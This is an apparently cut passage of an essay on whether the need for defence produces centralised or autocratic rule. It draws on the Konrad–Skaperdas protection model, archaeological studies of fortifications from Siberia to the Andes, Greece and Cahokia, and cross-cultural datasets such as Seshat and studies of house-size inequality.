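Olson's theory explains why people might prefer one resident bandit to many passing ones. It doesn't show that they would do better under him than by defending themselves, and it leaves unclear how one bandit gets rid of the others. *The market for protection and the origin of the state* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2010) puts self-defence, a single ruler and rival rulers into one model. It begins with peasants who have no common defence. In the simplest example, a peasant who spends a share x of his time on guard keeps a share x of his crop. He has only 1 − x of his time left for farming, so he ends up with x(1 − x). He does best by standing guard half the time, which leaves him a quarter of what he could have grown in peace. Anyone can become a bandit instead, and people do so until bandits get no more than peasants. Half the people end up as bandits, and total output is a quarter of what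 it could be.

Guarding together is more efficient than guarding alone. In one example, if everyone gives 4% of their time to a common guard, each is as well protected as if they had spent 20% guarding alone. Peasants who organise this themselves are better off than under anarchy, and so are the remaining bandits. But each peasant in a group of k gets only 1/k of the benefit of his own contribution, so contributions shrink as the group grows. Self-governing groups therefore stay close to the smallest size at which a common guard is possible.

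A ruler can organise the guard on a larger scale in return for tribute, but the men who protect the grain from bandits can also take it. If the ruler is no better at taking grain than the bandits were, and needs only a small elite corps, output rises but he keeps the whole gain, leaving the peasants as well off as they were under anarchy. If he is better at taking it, the peasants are worse off. In one example with no bandits left, each peasant keeps about 15% of what he could have grown in peace, compared with 25% under anarchy. If the elite corps takes up more than a sixth of the population, total output also falls below its level under anarchy, contrary to what Olson and Martin McGuire had argued.

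The ruler's profits attract rivals, and competition then makes things worse. Peasants tied to the land cannot move to a cheaper protector, so the lords need not lower their price. They compete by hiring warriors and seizing one another's peasants. New lords keep appearing until a lord earns little more than a farmer. By then, nearly everything the common guard had saved goes to guards, warriors and lords.

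Self-governing communities fare worst among such lords. In Konrad and Skaperdas's example, a community surrounded by L lords must spend (L − 1)/L of its members' time on war to remain independent, which is half their time with two lords and three-quarters with four. This leaves too little time for farming and guarding against bandits. The members would be better off as a lord's subjects, so in the long run no such communities exist.

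Konrad and Skaperdas regard this as strong evidence that self-government is hard to sustain among predators. They also say that it might survive in other models, and mention the city-states of Mesopotamia, Greece and Italy as possible exceptions. Their result depends heavily on their assumptions. The common guard follows the summed rule, so free-riding keeps the groups small. Each community also faces the lords alone, although allies in Spolaore's model needed less than a quarter of the arms that independent populations did. And a warrior defending his home is no more effective than one attacking it, so walls and mountains give no advantage. Self-governed protection should therefore last longest where predators are weak or far away, where neighbours can rely on each other, or where defence takes fewer resources than attack. The last condition links the offence-defence balance directly to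 political freedom, since people in a small community have more time for other work when defence takes less effort.

### What to ask of a particular defence

Real defences often mix the rules, so it makes more sense to ask whether each part needs a centre than whether the whole defence does. A town wall is only as good as its lowest stretch, while each extra man strengthens the garrison, and the town needs only one good design for the gate. The townspeople could hire one engineer to design the gate, pay the garrison from a common fund and leave each district to maintain its own stretch of wall under inspection. How the contributions to each part combine determines what has to be done jointly, and by whom.

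The need for a centre also depends on whether the group can exclude anyone. On the island, a community that neglects its dike floods its neighbours too, so they have to help it or force it to build. If they could build inner dikes, the other four could leave the fifth to the sea, and that threat would probably be enough to make it contribute. Exclusion lets a group collect contributions without a ruler, since those who don't contribute lose their protection. But whoever decides who is inside then has the same power over the members as the owner of an irrigation headgate has over farmers.

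Finally, some defences can be turned on the people they defend. Guards can take what they protect, but nobody can collect tribute with a dike. The power to cut a company off the internet is more like a guard in this respect, and a software patch is more like a dike. Skaperdas gives the example of Brinks, a firm that guards other people's money. If its employees didn't have to fear lawsuits and prison, little besides social norms would stop them from extorting their clients. The law can restrain Brinks because the state has far more force than Brinks does. Nothing stronger exists to restrain the strongest force in a society, so any check on it has to come from dividing control over it, as Averland does with its army.

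## What excavated fortifications show

People fortified their settlements for thousands of years before anyone recorded who ordered the work. *Global Perspectives on Landscapes of Warfare* (Ikehara-Tsukayama and Vargas Ruiz, 2022) collects eleven studies of how communities in Eurasia and the Americas reshaped their land for war. To interpret such remains, archaeologists first have to decide whether a wall was built for defence, and then work out who organised the building, which is much harder.

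### Telling a fort from a fence

Ditches and walls can serve non-military purposes, such as draining fields or keeping cattle in. According to BLDGBLOG's *The Baffler* (2012), the archaeologists Lawrence Keeley, Marisa Fontana and Russell Quick singled out ditches with a V-shaped cross-section, defended gates, and bastions as military features.

A V-shaped ditch 6 metres wide and 4 metres deep has a cross-section of 12 square metres. A square ditch that takes the same amount of digging is only about 3.5 metres wide and deep. The V is harder to jump across and climb out of, but it makes a poor irrigation channel because its wide surface loses water to evaporation. A "baffled" gate has a bend in its passage, so attackers can't run straight through and have to expose their flanks. Ideally for the defenders, the bend forces attackers to turn left, exposing their right side, where a soldier carries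 no shield. Bastions stick out from a wall so that defenders can shoot along its face.

Many walls lack some or all of these features. In the Andes, archaeologists have doubted that certain walled hilltops were forts because the walls have gaps or several doors, the site has no water, or there are tombs beside the walls. One wall in Peru's Santa Valley runs, with breaks, for 74 kilometres, which is far too long to man. Arkush and Stanish (2005), in *Interpreting Conflict in the Ancient Andes*, reply that their colleagues are judging these sites by the standards of medieval castles. Walls take a lot of work to build, so people usually build the least that will stop the enemies they have. A village could manage without a well if its enemies could never keep up a siege. Tombs don't rule out fighting either, since people can bury their dead behind a wall and also defend it.

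Enclosures can also be mistaken for forts. Archaeologists have usually taken the enclosed Sintashta-Petrovka settlements on the Eurasian steppe, from around 2000 BC, for forts. Igor Chechushkov, a contributor to the volume by Ikehara-Tsukayama and Vargas Ruiz, analysed wind patterns there and argues that the enclosures may have sheltered people and herds from freezing winds and floods. Some communities at war built no walls. In the Colombian lowlands, between about AD 950 and 1550, people protected themselves by crowding into large villages separated by empty land.

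### Who gave the orders

Archaeologists often begin by estimating how much labour a fortification took. If the V-shaped ditch described above ran for a kilometre around a village, its builders would have moved 12,000 cubic metres of earth. At 2 cubic metres per person per day, that is 6,000 days of work. A chief could have ordered 200 people to finish it in a month, but 100 villagers could also have agreed to dig for ten days every autumn and finished in six years. Layers of silt between stages of digging might reveal the slower method. Evidence of quick digging is more ambiguous, because frightened neighbours can work fast without a chief.

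Ikehara-Tsukayama and Vargas Ruiz write that the scale of fortifications usually reflects the size of the available workforce and how well a society's institutions can coordinate large groups. But such an institution could be a council, so a big wall isn't by itself evidence of a single ruler.

If each stretch of a town's wall has its own style, separate groups probably built the different parts. A uniform wall suggests a single design, though the builders may have copied it from a neighbouring town or hired one engineer. Inner walls are more revealing, especially around a large house, where they suggest that the owner wanted protection or distance from his neighbours. An open space behind an inner wall might instead have been a last refuge for everybody.

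Finally, archaeologists look for elites. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, a study of 10,000 years of Andean history, counts a regional society as a state if it had a clear political centre and large differences in wealth, status and monuments. The study warns that several of its classifications are debatable.

Jennings and Earle (2023), in *Social Stratification, Genealogical Distance, and State Formation in Early Hawaii*, give two cases that show how ruins can mislead about a ruler's power. By the eighth century AD, the Wari of the central Andes had large cities and impressive monuments, but Jennings and Earle conclude that competing kin groups, each with its own elite, ran the polity. Eighteenth-century Hawaiian kings ruled states formed by conquest, and their subjects regarded them as gods. But Hawaii had no cities, and most people lived in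 scattered settlements of a few hundred. Someone with only the ruins would probably guess that Wari had the more powerful ruler. For Hawaii, there are also native histories and European explorers' reports.

### Forts before farming

Around 6000 BC, people who lived by hunting and fishing fortified a sandy spit above the Amnya river in western Siberia. *The world's oldest-known promontory fort* (Piezonka, Chairkina and colleagues, 2023) describes the banks, ditches and wooden palisades that protected the tip of the spit, and the traces of ten houses dug partly into the ground there. The settlement burned down repeatedly, probably in attacks. If its inhabitants stored fish oil, dried fish and frozen meat, as people in the region still do, raiders would have had something worth taking. Archaeologists know of about eight Stone Age forts in the region, and hunter-gatherers there kept building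 forts for almost eight thousand years.

Amnya shows that people could build fortifications without farming or a state. It is less clear whether the people there had a chief. The houses ranged from about 13 to 41 square metres, and the largest stood at the tip of the spit. A large house might have belonged to a chief or to a large family. Ten more houses stood 50 metres outside the defences. Piezonka and colleagues interpret the site as a hierarchical settlement with a citadel and an outer yard, but they also point out that people can coordinate defensive building without a central authority.

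In the same region, builders later began fortifying single large houses rather than whole hamlets. Ikehara-Tsukayama and Vargas Ruiz ask whether this marks the rise of war leaders. If it does, the change came after people had been defending themselves in groups for a very long time.

They also summarise the anthropologist Paul Roscoe's argument that people under threat cooperate more readily in defence than in attack, which takes a stronger motive or a central command. This is plausible because a man who stays at home during a raid misses a share of the loot, while one who neglects his part of the palisade risks his own children's lives. Roscoe is known for his work on New Guinea, where villagers often lived behind palisades or on ridges. The long record of highland warfare there without chiefdoms fits his argument, although it doesn't show how much authority leaders had inside each village.

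A new weapon can also bring people together without a conqueror. The bow and arrow came into use in the lower Missouri valley between about AD 400 and 850. Kerry Nichols found that communities there settled in clusters within sight of one another and built no forts. Nichols argues that the threat of a deadlier weapon encouraged them to cooperate in larger groups. This is one of the closer archaeological parallels to AI-enabled threats, because a bow is cheap and almost anyone can learn to make one. But arrows don't fly far, and neighbours who saw an attack could come and help, whereas people can't always detect a cyberattack or an infection in time to do so.

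### One lake, two outcomes

In the northern basin of Lake Titicaca, in southern Peru, war accompanied the rise of one dominant polity in the first century AD, but more than a thousand years later it kept many small polities politically separate.

In the first millennium BC the basin had two leading centres, Taraco and Pukara. According to ScienceBlog's *What is war good for?*, Taraco had roughly 5,000 people and Pukara about 10,000 at its peak. Charles Stanish and Abigail Levine of the University of California, Los Angeles, excavated at Taraco from 2004 to 2006 and found that a huge fire had swept through it in the first century AD. Archaeology's *War Begets State* (2012) describes a layer of ash and debris about 35 metres long in a high-status residential area, where the heat had melted adobe walls. Farming, pottery and obsidian working declined afterwards.

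Stanish and Levine attribute the destruction at Taraco to war rather than accident or ritual, because it was extensive and they found no sign of rebuilding. Carvings, textiles and pottery with images of severed heads suggest that raids had already gone on for centuries. Pukara became dominant in the region at about the time Taraco fell.

The fire is good evidence that somebody attacked Taraco, but it doesn't show who did. Even if it was Pukara, the case resembles Monte Albán's destruction of Tilcajete in that one centre grew by eliminating its rival, not because its own people needed more protection. Stanish doesn't think war alone was enough for states to develop, and in an interview with HistoryNet he named ritualised labour and trade as the other factors.

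In the later case, many people in the Andean highlands moved into fortified hilltop settlements after the Wari state broke up around AD 1000. According to *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict*, these hillforts were often only a few kilometres apart in the Nazca highlands. The Colla people built hillforts around Lake Titicaca. Ikehara-Tsukayama and Vargas Ruiz, drawing on Elizabeth Arkush's research, report that the forts made it very difficult to conquer a neighbour, and that no local lord united the region. The fighting continued until the Incas conquered the region in the fifteenth century.

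Carneiro's circumscription theory can't easily explain the difference, because the lake and the mountains were the same in both periods. The offence-defence balance explains it better. Someone was able to burn Taraco's elite quarter, whereas a Colla lord who wanted his neighbour's land had to take a walled hilltop and then another a few kilometres further on, so victories didn't accumulate.

That explanation is plausible but far from proven. The early contest was between two large towns, while the later one began among the fragments of older states. Climate and population may also have differed, and the study of 10,000 years of Andean history found that both help predict when people lived in peace.

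The Colla's independence brought them serious hardship. Crowding onto hilltops forced them into riskier ways of farming, and the forts that protected them also prolonged the wars. They still had lords, and the walls don't show whether anyone could restrain those lords. The Incas later moved the Colla down to the valley floor. Across the Andes, settlements became less defensive under Inca rule, which suggests that the empire did suppress local warfare. This is fair evidence for the view that only a central power can end a dangerous stalemate, although the Incas imposed this peace by conquest.

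### When the enemy was larger

The best evidence linking defence to central rule comes from places with a much stronger neighbour. Co Loa, in the Red River Delta of Vietnam, became a large fortified capital in the last few centuries BC. Nam Kim and Russell Quick connect the rise of the polity with this massive reshaping of the land. Ikehara-Tsukayama and Vargas Ruiz summarise Kim and Quick's explanation as a combination of refugees arriving from China, the threat of a Chinese invasion, and pressure from local rivals. Co Loa's builders combined local and Chinese architectural features, so they may have learned from the Chinese.

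Co Loa is more relevant to defence than Taraco is, because nobody had to conquer its builders for this to happen. The fortifications imply a large workforce and probably a strong central organisation. They don't show whether people formed that organisation out of fear or whether existing rulers used the danger to enlarge it.

The Nepeña valley on the Peruvian coast preserves more of the sequence. From about 550 to 150 BC, people in the middle valley built dozens of forts and walls. Hugo Ikehara-Tsukayama argues that they feared one another and a stronger enemy, perhaps a large polity in the lower valley. They first formed a defensive alliance. In the next period, the population fell sharply and gathered in two large hilltop settlements, and he believes a single polity had replaced the alliance. These stages fit the worry that an alliance may be only a step towards central rule, but they also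 show that the step can take centuries.

In central China between about 3000 and 2000 BC, only some settlements had walls, although violence was widespread. James Williams tested and rejected several explanations, most of them ecological. He suggests that leaders strengthened their position by offering protection against raids. This is close to the bargain the landowner offered the town, and communities without walls may have had no such patron.

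Evidence from Japan makes it harder to measure power by counting walls. During the Yayoi era, people in competing chiefdoms built fortified villages, which Takehiko Matsugi interprets as symbols of communal identity. As one chiefdom came to dominate its region and a state later formed, the village defences declined. The labour that had gone into them went into enormous royal tombs instead, and the ruler became the symbol of the whole community. Central rule may therefore leave fewer fortified villages behind, because rulers stop neighbours from fighting or put their labour to other uses.

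### Greek cities and their walls

Greek city walls are especially relevant to this debate because many of the cities behind them had citizen governments. The archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass thought that the earliest walls, built after about 1000 BC, were local responses to danger, such as piracy in the islands. Ancient World Magazine's *Fear and fortifications in early Greece* notes that many scholars have simply assumed this motive. For the later Archaic period, which ended around 500 BC, Snodgrass proposed instead that walls had become a physical expression of the city-state's politics and grew more alike wherever that system prevailed.

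Brouwers broadly agrees in *Ancient Greek walls, politics, and power*. He counts about fifteen fortified sites from before 700 BC, excluding reused Bronze Age ones, and about twenty more from 700 to 550 BC. Far more date from after 550 BC or from an uncertain date in the sixth century. Over the same centuries, armies grew, the major cities gained territory, and political control became more centralized.

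Population growth could have caused all of these changes. The number of Greek speakers grew from about 330,000 around 1000 BC to at least 8 million by 323 BC, according to Ober's *The Rise and Fall of Classical Greece*. More people meant more towns to fortify, more workers to build the walls and more neighbours to fight, whether or not the walls themselves had any political effect.

Walls mattered to a city's independence. Conquerors usually tore them down, which made the defeat visible and left the losers less able to resist again. Brouwers also takes up Adam T. Smith's argument that monumental buildings help to create power as well as display it. The leading families who built a city's walls could point to them as a reason for others to accept their authority. On this view, a wall could concentrate power even if nobody ever attacked the city.

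Josiah Ober, a historian of Greece, and the political scientist Barry Weingast are associated with a more hopeful view, that walls helped democracies and small states survive. Ober's article supports part of this. By the late fourth century BC there were about 1,000 more or less independent city-states, and although some joined federal leagues, no central government ever ruled them all. In some regions citizens had resisted local elites who tried to restore the hierarchies of the Bronze Age. Their communities could mobilise more fighting men than more hierarchical neighbours. They also protected property, which encouraged investment, and other communities copied their institutions.

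Ober discusses walls late in his account, when he turns to the period after Philip II of Macedon and his son Alexander took over much of the Greek world. The warlords who followed Alexander were predatory, but stone walls and trained citizen soldiers made the cities hard targets, so the warlords taxed them at moderate rates instead of trying to sack them.

Suppose a king could carry off 300 talents of silver from a city. Without walls, capturing it costs him 50, so he gains 250 and will spare the city only for a tribute larger than that. With walls, the siege costs 280, so he gains only 20 and will accept a much smaller tribute. The walls save the citizens up to 230 talents, even if nobody attacks. Unlike the peasants in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, the citizens can limit what their protector takes.

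Ober's argument is about walls and soldiers together, so it doesn't show what walls achieved alone. It also doesn't show that walls made any city democratic, because in his account citizen government had other origins and walls later helped preserve cities that already had it. A walled city under a tyrant could have made the same bargain with a king. Some Greeks did connect walls with politics. The Spartans opposed city walls, probably because of their aristocratic outlook, and Plato also criticised them, while Aristotle defended their use under strict conditions. But these views are evidence about political attitudes rather than the effects of walls, and Sparta managed without walls for centuries.

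The protection also had limits. Philip and Alexander hired Greek military engineers and used their expertise against the Greek cities. Rome later ended the strong civic institutions that Ober admires. Even at their best, these governments let only native adult men take part, in societies that held many slaves. The Greek case shows that fortified small states could stay self-governing for a long time among dangerous neighbours, and could get tolerable terms from stronger ones. It gives no reason to think that walls would produce self-government where it didn't already exist.

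### What the ground doesn't preserve

To find out whether defence created rulers, an archaeologist needs to know which came first, and often needs dates accurate to within a generation. Suppose tests date a town's wall to between AD 50 and 150, and its palace to between AD 80 and 180. The palace could be up to 70 years older than the wall, and a ruler may have ordered the wall. Or the wall could be up to 130 years older than the palace, which may have belonged to a great-grandson of the guards' first commander.

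The dates of real sites are often unreliable too. In ScienceBlog's account, people lived at Pukara until AD 200, while Archaeology's *Peru* (2011) dates its collapse to around AD 400. At Amnya, the first excavators dated the houses outside the fort to the fourth millennium BC, about two thousand years after the fort's main occupation. On that dating, the site was two settlements from different periods rather than a citadel with an outer yard. Piezonka and colleagues later obtained eleven new radiocarbon dates, which indicated that the two were roughly contemporary. The new dates also indicated that part of the defences was one or two centuries older than the houses tested inside them.

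More dates help. Arkush used a series of them in *War, Chronology, and Causality in the Titicaca Basin* to separate the building of hillforts from their occupation, abandonment and reuse. But even exact dates would leave out most of what matters about power. House sizes from many fortified sites can show whether wealth became more unequal, but rich families don't always rule. Historians know mainly from written accounts how councils shared power among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcallan, a Mexican state that held out against the Aztecs. An excavator might find the same gate and foundations whether the townspeople had given the keys to three wardens or the landowner had kept the only one, and would find no trace of the rule that let the townspeople dismiss their captain after one season.

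## Global comparisons of past societies

Archaeologists can cite Co Loa as evidence that danger creates rulers and the Colla hillforts as evidence that it doesn't. To look for general patterns, researchers have coded large numbers of past societies by common rules. Their results seem to conflict. In one study, the spread of iron weapons and cavalry is the best predictor of large states with many levels of authority. In another, fortified settlements were no more unequal than unfortified ones for thousands of years. In a third, a polity's size is a poor predictor of how autocratic it was.

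### Iron, horses and the size of states

Seshat, a database of world history, holds more than a hundred variables on 373 societies that existed between 9600 BC and AD 1900. They come from 35 areas in ten world regions. Each region includes at least one area where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between, so the sample covers more than famous empires. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat to test 17 possible causes of political growth against one another.

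They measured growth in three ways. Scale combines a polity's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. It is expressed as a base-10 logarithm, so 3 corresponds to about a thousand people, 4 to ten thousand and 6 to a million. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the pattern of settlements. Specialised government counts how many of 11 features were present, such as full-time officials, professional soldiers, a legal code and courts.

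The researchers tested possible causes proposed by rival theories of the state, including crop yields, irrigation, trade, class divisions, belief in moralising gods, and military technology. For each century, they checked which of these helped to predict a society's scale, hierarchy or government a hundred years later, after accounting for what the society was already like. They used this delay because if irrigation produces large states, it should come first. Otherwise, the two could occur together just because states dig canals. The researchers tried more than 100,000 combinations of causes and favoured those that fitted the data well with few terms.

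The spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor of a society's scale, hierarchy and specialised government. Crop yields also predicted all three, and the length of time since a region took up farming predicted scale and hierarchy. A broader score for military technology predicted hierarchy and specialised government, but its link with scale was too weak to distinguish from chance. Neither irrigation nor a measure of public works such as roads and granaries remained as a predictor, which counts against Wittfogel's account of how states grew.

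Turchin and colleagues publish their equation for scale, so anyone can work out how large the effect is. Leaving out random variation, it is

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16C.

S is a polity's scale now, and S′ is its scale a century later. A is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, and L is the number of years since farming became common. C is 0 in a region with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 in a region with both. Because the squared term is negative, growth slows as a polity's scale increases, and its scale levels off where S′ equals S.

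In a region with a yield of 1, 3,000 years of farming, and no iron or cavalry, setting S′ equal to S gives S² − 5S + 2 = 0. The stable solution is about 4.56, or some 36,000 people. When iron and cavalry both arrive, C adds 0.32 and the condition becomes S² − 5S − 6 = 0. The solution is then 6, or a million people, about 27 times as many. Doubling the crop yield instead would raise the stable size to only about 125,000.

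If nothing else changes, the polity has about 330,000 people four centuries after iron and cavalry arrive, only a third of its eventual size. Turchin and colleagues see roughly the same pace in the historical record, where very large empires appeared in each of the main regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did. These population figures are only illustrative, because the published coefficients are rounded and small changes in them shift the result a good deal.

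The new ways of fighting probably helped cause the growth. Mounted warfare began among stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas, so large states can't have invented it. *Rise of the war machines*, a companion study, found that military technology depended on world population, links between regions, iron and horse riding, while the size and government of individual polities made little difference. An earlier model, in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013), explained 65% of the variation in where and when large societies spread, but 16% when the diffusion of military technology was left out.

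The Americas are close to a natural experiment because people there had no horses to ride until the Spaniards brought them in the sixteenth century. By the eighteenth century, the Comanche had taken up riding and controlled the whole southern Great Plains. In Hawaii, Kamehameha I united the islands very soon after he could get Western weapons.

All of this is much better evidence about attack than about defence. Kamehameha and the Comanche used the new weapons to dominate their neighbours. The general score for military technology adds up 46 yes-or-no items, combining defensive structures with weapons, armour and pack animals, so a village scores higher whether it builds a palisade or acquires swords. The study therefore can't distinguish people who joined forces for protection from people who were absorbed by a conqueror. The theory behind it involves both, since it holds that deadlier weapons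 raise the risk of annihilation and that badly organised societies then lose out to better organised ones.

Iron also made better farming tools, so some of its effect may have come through food. Iron and cavalry spread so closely together that Turchin and colleagues could not estimate their effects separately. They had to fill many gaps in the data statistically, and they want a much fuller sample of Africa and the Americas. They call their causal conclusions provisional because a cause that nobody has coded could explain the pattern.

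The choice of outcomes matters more than these difficulties for the question of unchecked power, because none of the three measures records whether anyone could overrule the ruler. A society even gains points for courts, professional judges and promotion on merit, all of which can restrain a ruler. Averland would score above Tarn on every one of them.

### The book and its critics

Turchin's *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) develops the argument at length. According to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where he works, the book argues that competition between societies pushed them to grow, and that this produced both oppression and institutions that help people cooperate and live better. So even the leading theory that war built the state doesn't predict that the surviving societies will be despotic.

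The historian Walter Scheidel reviewed the book in *Toward a New Universal History?* (Scheidel, 2026). He is sympathetic to this kind of work and sets aside whether its conclusions are right. He reports that in a survey of 536 polities, a single dimension captures 79% of the variation in social complexity, and he complains that historians ignore such findings. He found that only one of the 20 most recent works to cite an earlier book by Turchin was on a historical subject, the Byzantine Empire. This neglect also hurts the database, because specialists in a period are most likely to notice when somebody has coded it badly.

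Scheidel names one case that the theory explains poorly, that of the Incas, who built an enormous and varied empire without iron or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies, but Scheidel thinks this explains little. The exception is important here because the Incas took over the Colla hillforts that had frustrated local lords for centuries. They did so even though they lacked the variable that best predicts large states elsewhere.

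*Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory* compares Turchin's conclusions with a separate University of Pittsburgh dataset on chiefdoms. ("Cliodynamics" is Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history.) The paper concludes that the evidence, despite its methodological weaknesses, supports several routes to the state rather than one. More independent data would help. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which use Seshat, so an error in that database could affect most of the field.

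### Walls and the size of houses

Archaeologists can study societies that left no written records by comparing house sizes. They summarise the differences with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 as a single house accounts for nearly all the space. In a hamlet of five houses, each covering 50 square metres, it is 0. If one house covers 200 square metres instead, it is 0.3, and if that house covers 300, it is 0.4.

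*War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* (McCoy, Birch and colleagues, 2025) compared house sizes at 770 sites around the world. Specialists in each region judged whether a site had fortifications when people lived in the houses. About 13,400 of the roughly 39,000 houses were in fortified settlements.

Between ten and six thousand years ago, houses in fortified settlements were as equal in size as those in open ones, or slightly more so. In south-west Asia this lasted for some four thousand years after farming began. McCoy and colleagues found no time or place where fortified settlements were significantly more equal, so the word "reduced" in the title has weak support. The early sites are stronger evidence against the opposite claim, that fortified villages soon end up with a few large houses and many small ones.

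In south-west Asia the pattern changed between about 4300 and 2100 BC, after which fortified settlements had clearly more unequal houses. McCoy and colleagues link the change to government. They classify societies as either more or less "collective", according to how widely people shared in governing. Among the less collective societies, fortified settlements were more unequal throughout the world.

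The study illustrates this with two pairs of Gini figures, 0.299 and 0.406 for south-west Asia and 0.200 and 0.270 for south-eastern North America. It doesn't label them, but the context implies that all four come from less collective societies, with the lower figure in each pair for open settlements and the higher for fortified ones. A reader could easily mistake them for a comparison of more and less collective societies. The gap in south-west Asia is about the same as the gap between the hamlet whose largest house covers 200 square metres and the one whose largest covers 300.

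Government seems to explain where inequality rose, and farming seems to explain how long it lasted. Harvests were limited mainly by labour in some societies and by land in others. Inequality at fortified sites persisted in south-west Asia, where land became the limit, but soon faded in south-eastern North America, where labour was always the limit.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that richer families avoided showing off where labor was scarce, because a community's survival depended on holding a coalition together. Where land was scarce, property was worth more, and the rich may have learned to pay for fortifications that protected it. McCoy and colleagues present this as speculation, but it fits Carneiro's point about escape, because a family that can clear a new field elsewhere is hard to exploit.

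### Outer walls and citadels

Where a wall stands matters as much as whether it exists. The earliest fortified sites in the south-west Asian sample each had a single wall around the whole settlement. In the centuries before the change, some places began adding a second outer wall, while others built walls inside the settlement. At Mersin-Yumuktepe, in what is now southern Turkey, a fortified citadel stood in the middle of an undefended lower town. The site's Gini coefficient was 0.456.

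After the change, every fortified site with inner walls had a coefficient above 0.55, significantly higher than at other sites of the same size. McCoy and colleagues believe that these citadels protected the richest groups from their neighbours as well as from invaders. Unlike a wall around the whole town, a citadel protects only the people its owners let in.

One could also follow the other in the same place. McCoy and colleagues cite research by Adam Green and others, who argue that cities and citadels had separate origins. The first cities were large settlements with little inequality, and their walls enclosed people's homes. Citadels were small strongholds that a few people used to extract wealth, such as stored crops, from a much larger population. Many cities later acquired citadels, perhaps when growth slowed or when an elite took them over. If that is right, city walls that protected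 everyone at first may not have kept doing so.

### Cahokia

Inequality both rose and fell at Cahokia, a large fortified settlement in present-day Illinois. The settlement's rise around AD 1000 brought a period of peace to the region, and house sizes in the region's fortified settlements became more unequal from about that time. Cahokia's Gini coefficient ranged from 0.193 to 0.498 across periods. Around 1150 the inhabitants began building palisades that may have been the largest in the Americas.

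Nobody seems to have broken through Cahokia's defences. But people fought at other centres, and a double palisade burned down at about the time people left the part of the town it protected. Many people then abandoned a huge area around Cahokia, now called the Vacant Quarter. Droughts and floods probably hurt the harvests, and war may have hastened the departure. By 1250, fortified settlements in the region were again no more unequal than open ones.

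Inequality seems to have begun rising during the peace, well before the great palisades, which counts against a simple theory in which danger creates an elite. The ending fits the argument about land, since people who could farm elsewhere were able to leave Cahokia and its great houses.

McCoy and colleagues stress that they can't tell what caused what. One rival explanation is that people fought over the richest places. In south-west Asia, 10% of sites in the quarter with the smallest average houses had fortifications, compared with 81% in the quarter with the largest. If large houses reflect good harvests, fertile land could have attracted raiders and made some families rich, without the fortifications affecting anyone's wealth. Coverage is also thin outside a few regions, with at most 16 usable fortified sites each in Africa, Mesoamerica, Oceania and South America.

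House size can also miss inequality. At Great Zimbabwe, the capital of an African state, there is strong evidence of differences in wealth, but the house-size coefficient is only 0.256.

### Where rulers got their money

Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) tried to measure power itself in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*. Their sample has 40 observations of 31 polities, because they coded a few polities at more than one date. For each observation, a specialist used ruins, texts or both to answer up to 27 questions. These included whether rulers made decisions in a palace or a council house, whether power passed down a family, whether other institutions could check the ruler, and whether there was an open space where large numbers of people could gather.

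The answers add up to an autocracy index from 0 to 6, with up to four points for concentration of power and up to two for excluding ordinary people from government. Classical Athens, which had a large council chamber, falls toward the low end, while the Maya city of Tikal, where a complex of courts contained several throne rooms, falls toward the high end.

The researchers then compared the index with other features of each polity, one at a time. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. R² ranges from 0, where knowing one measure doesn't help predict the other, to 1, where it predicts the other perfectly.

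| Feature compared with the autocracy index | R² |
|---|---|
| Time since farming began | 0.047 |
| Population (logarithm) | 0.112 |
| Levels of hierarchy | 0.166 |
| Inequality in burials and valuable goods | 0.367 |
| Appointment of officials by kinship or loyalty | 0.533 |
| External revenue | 0.537 |
| Public ritual centred on spectacle and the ruler | 0.585 |

Larger polities and those with more levels of authority were somewhat more autocratic, but the relationship is weak. External revenue is a far better predictor of autocracy. Feinman and colleagues scored it by whether rulers had their own estates, relied on slaves or other forced labour, controlled resources such as mines, and controlled long-distance trade. A ruler with estates and a silver mine but neither of the other two sources would score 0.5.

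Their explanation resembles Tilly's account of bargaining over taxes but also covers officials. A ruler who relies on taxes needs competent people to assess and collect them, whereas one who owns a mine needs guards he can trust and tends to give offices to relatives and allies.

The link between autocracy and ritual is slightly stronger but less informative, because the two measures partly count the same thing. The ritual score depends partly on whether the ruler stood at the centre of ceremonies and claimed to be a god, while the autocracy index already includes monuments to the ruler and art about the dynasty. House sizes have a similar problem, since a palace raises both the index and housing inequality. The questions about revenue overlap much less with those about government.

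The study doesn't test the effects of defence, and it has no measure of how often enemies attacked or how much a polity spent on protection. Defence enters the index only through a question about whether the centre had a walled, closed or restricted precinct, which counts as a sign of autocracy. A wall around the whole town would not count, because the question is about something like a citadel. It is one of six questions in one of the index's six parts, so it adds at most about 0.17 points out of 6. That is too little to produce the main result, but using the index to test whether walls lead to autocracy would assume part of the answer.

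Monte Albán, which fortified its mountain and conquered the Valley of Oaxaca, ranks among the more collective governments on the index, and Feinman and colleagues think it remained so for more than a thousand years. If they are right, a city can fortify itself and conquer its neighbors without coming under one unchecked ruler. But the index measures how a polity governed from its capital, and conquered people, such as those of Tilcajete, whose town Monte Albán destroyed, may have had much less say.

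The result on revenue is tentative. Seven of the 40 observations are Rome at different dates, and none are from Africa. The authors scored polities they already knew well and revised the questions as they went, with a theory about revenue in mind. They reviewed one another's scores for consistency, but scores from coders who did not know the theory would be more convincing. Each comparison involves only two variables, so it can't show how much of the link with revenue would remain after controlling for wealth, region or war. Causation could also run the other way, since an unchecked ruler can more easily seize a source of revenue such as a mine.

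### Whether war favours exclusive leaders

In a chapter of *Alternative Pathways to Complexity*, edited by Fargher and Heredia Espinoza (2016), Peter Peregrine and Carol Ember looked for a direct link between war and the concentration of power. They distinguished leaders who share power broadly from "exclusive" leaders, who keep authority and contact with outsiders to themselves. Peregrine scored 11 societies on five questions worth one to four points each. Possible totals range from 5, for widely shared leadership, to 20, for the most exclusive.

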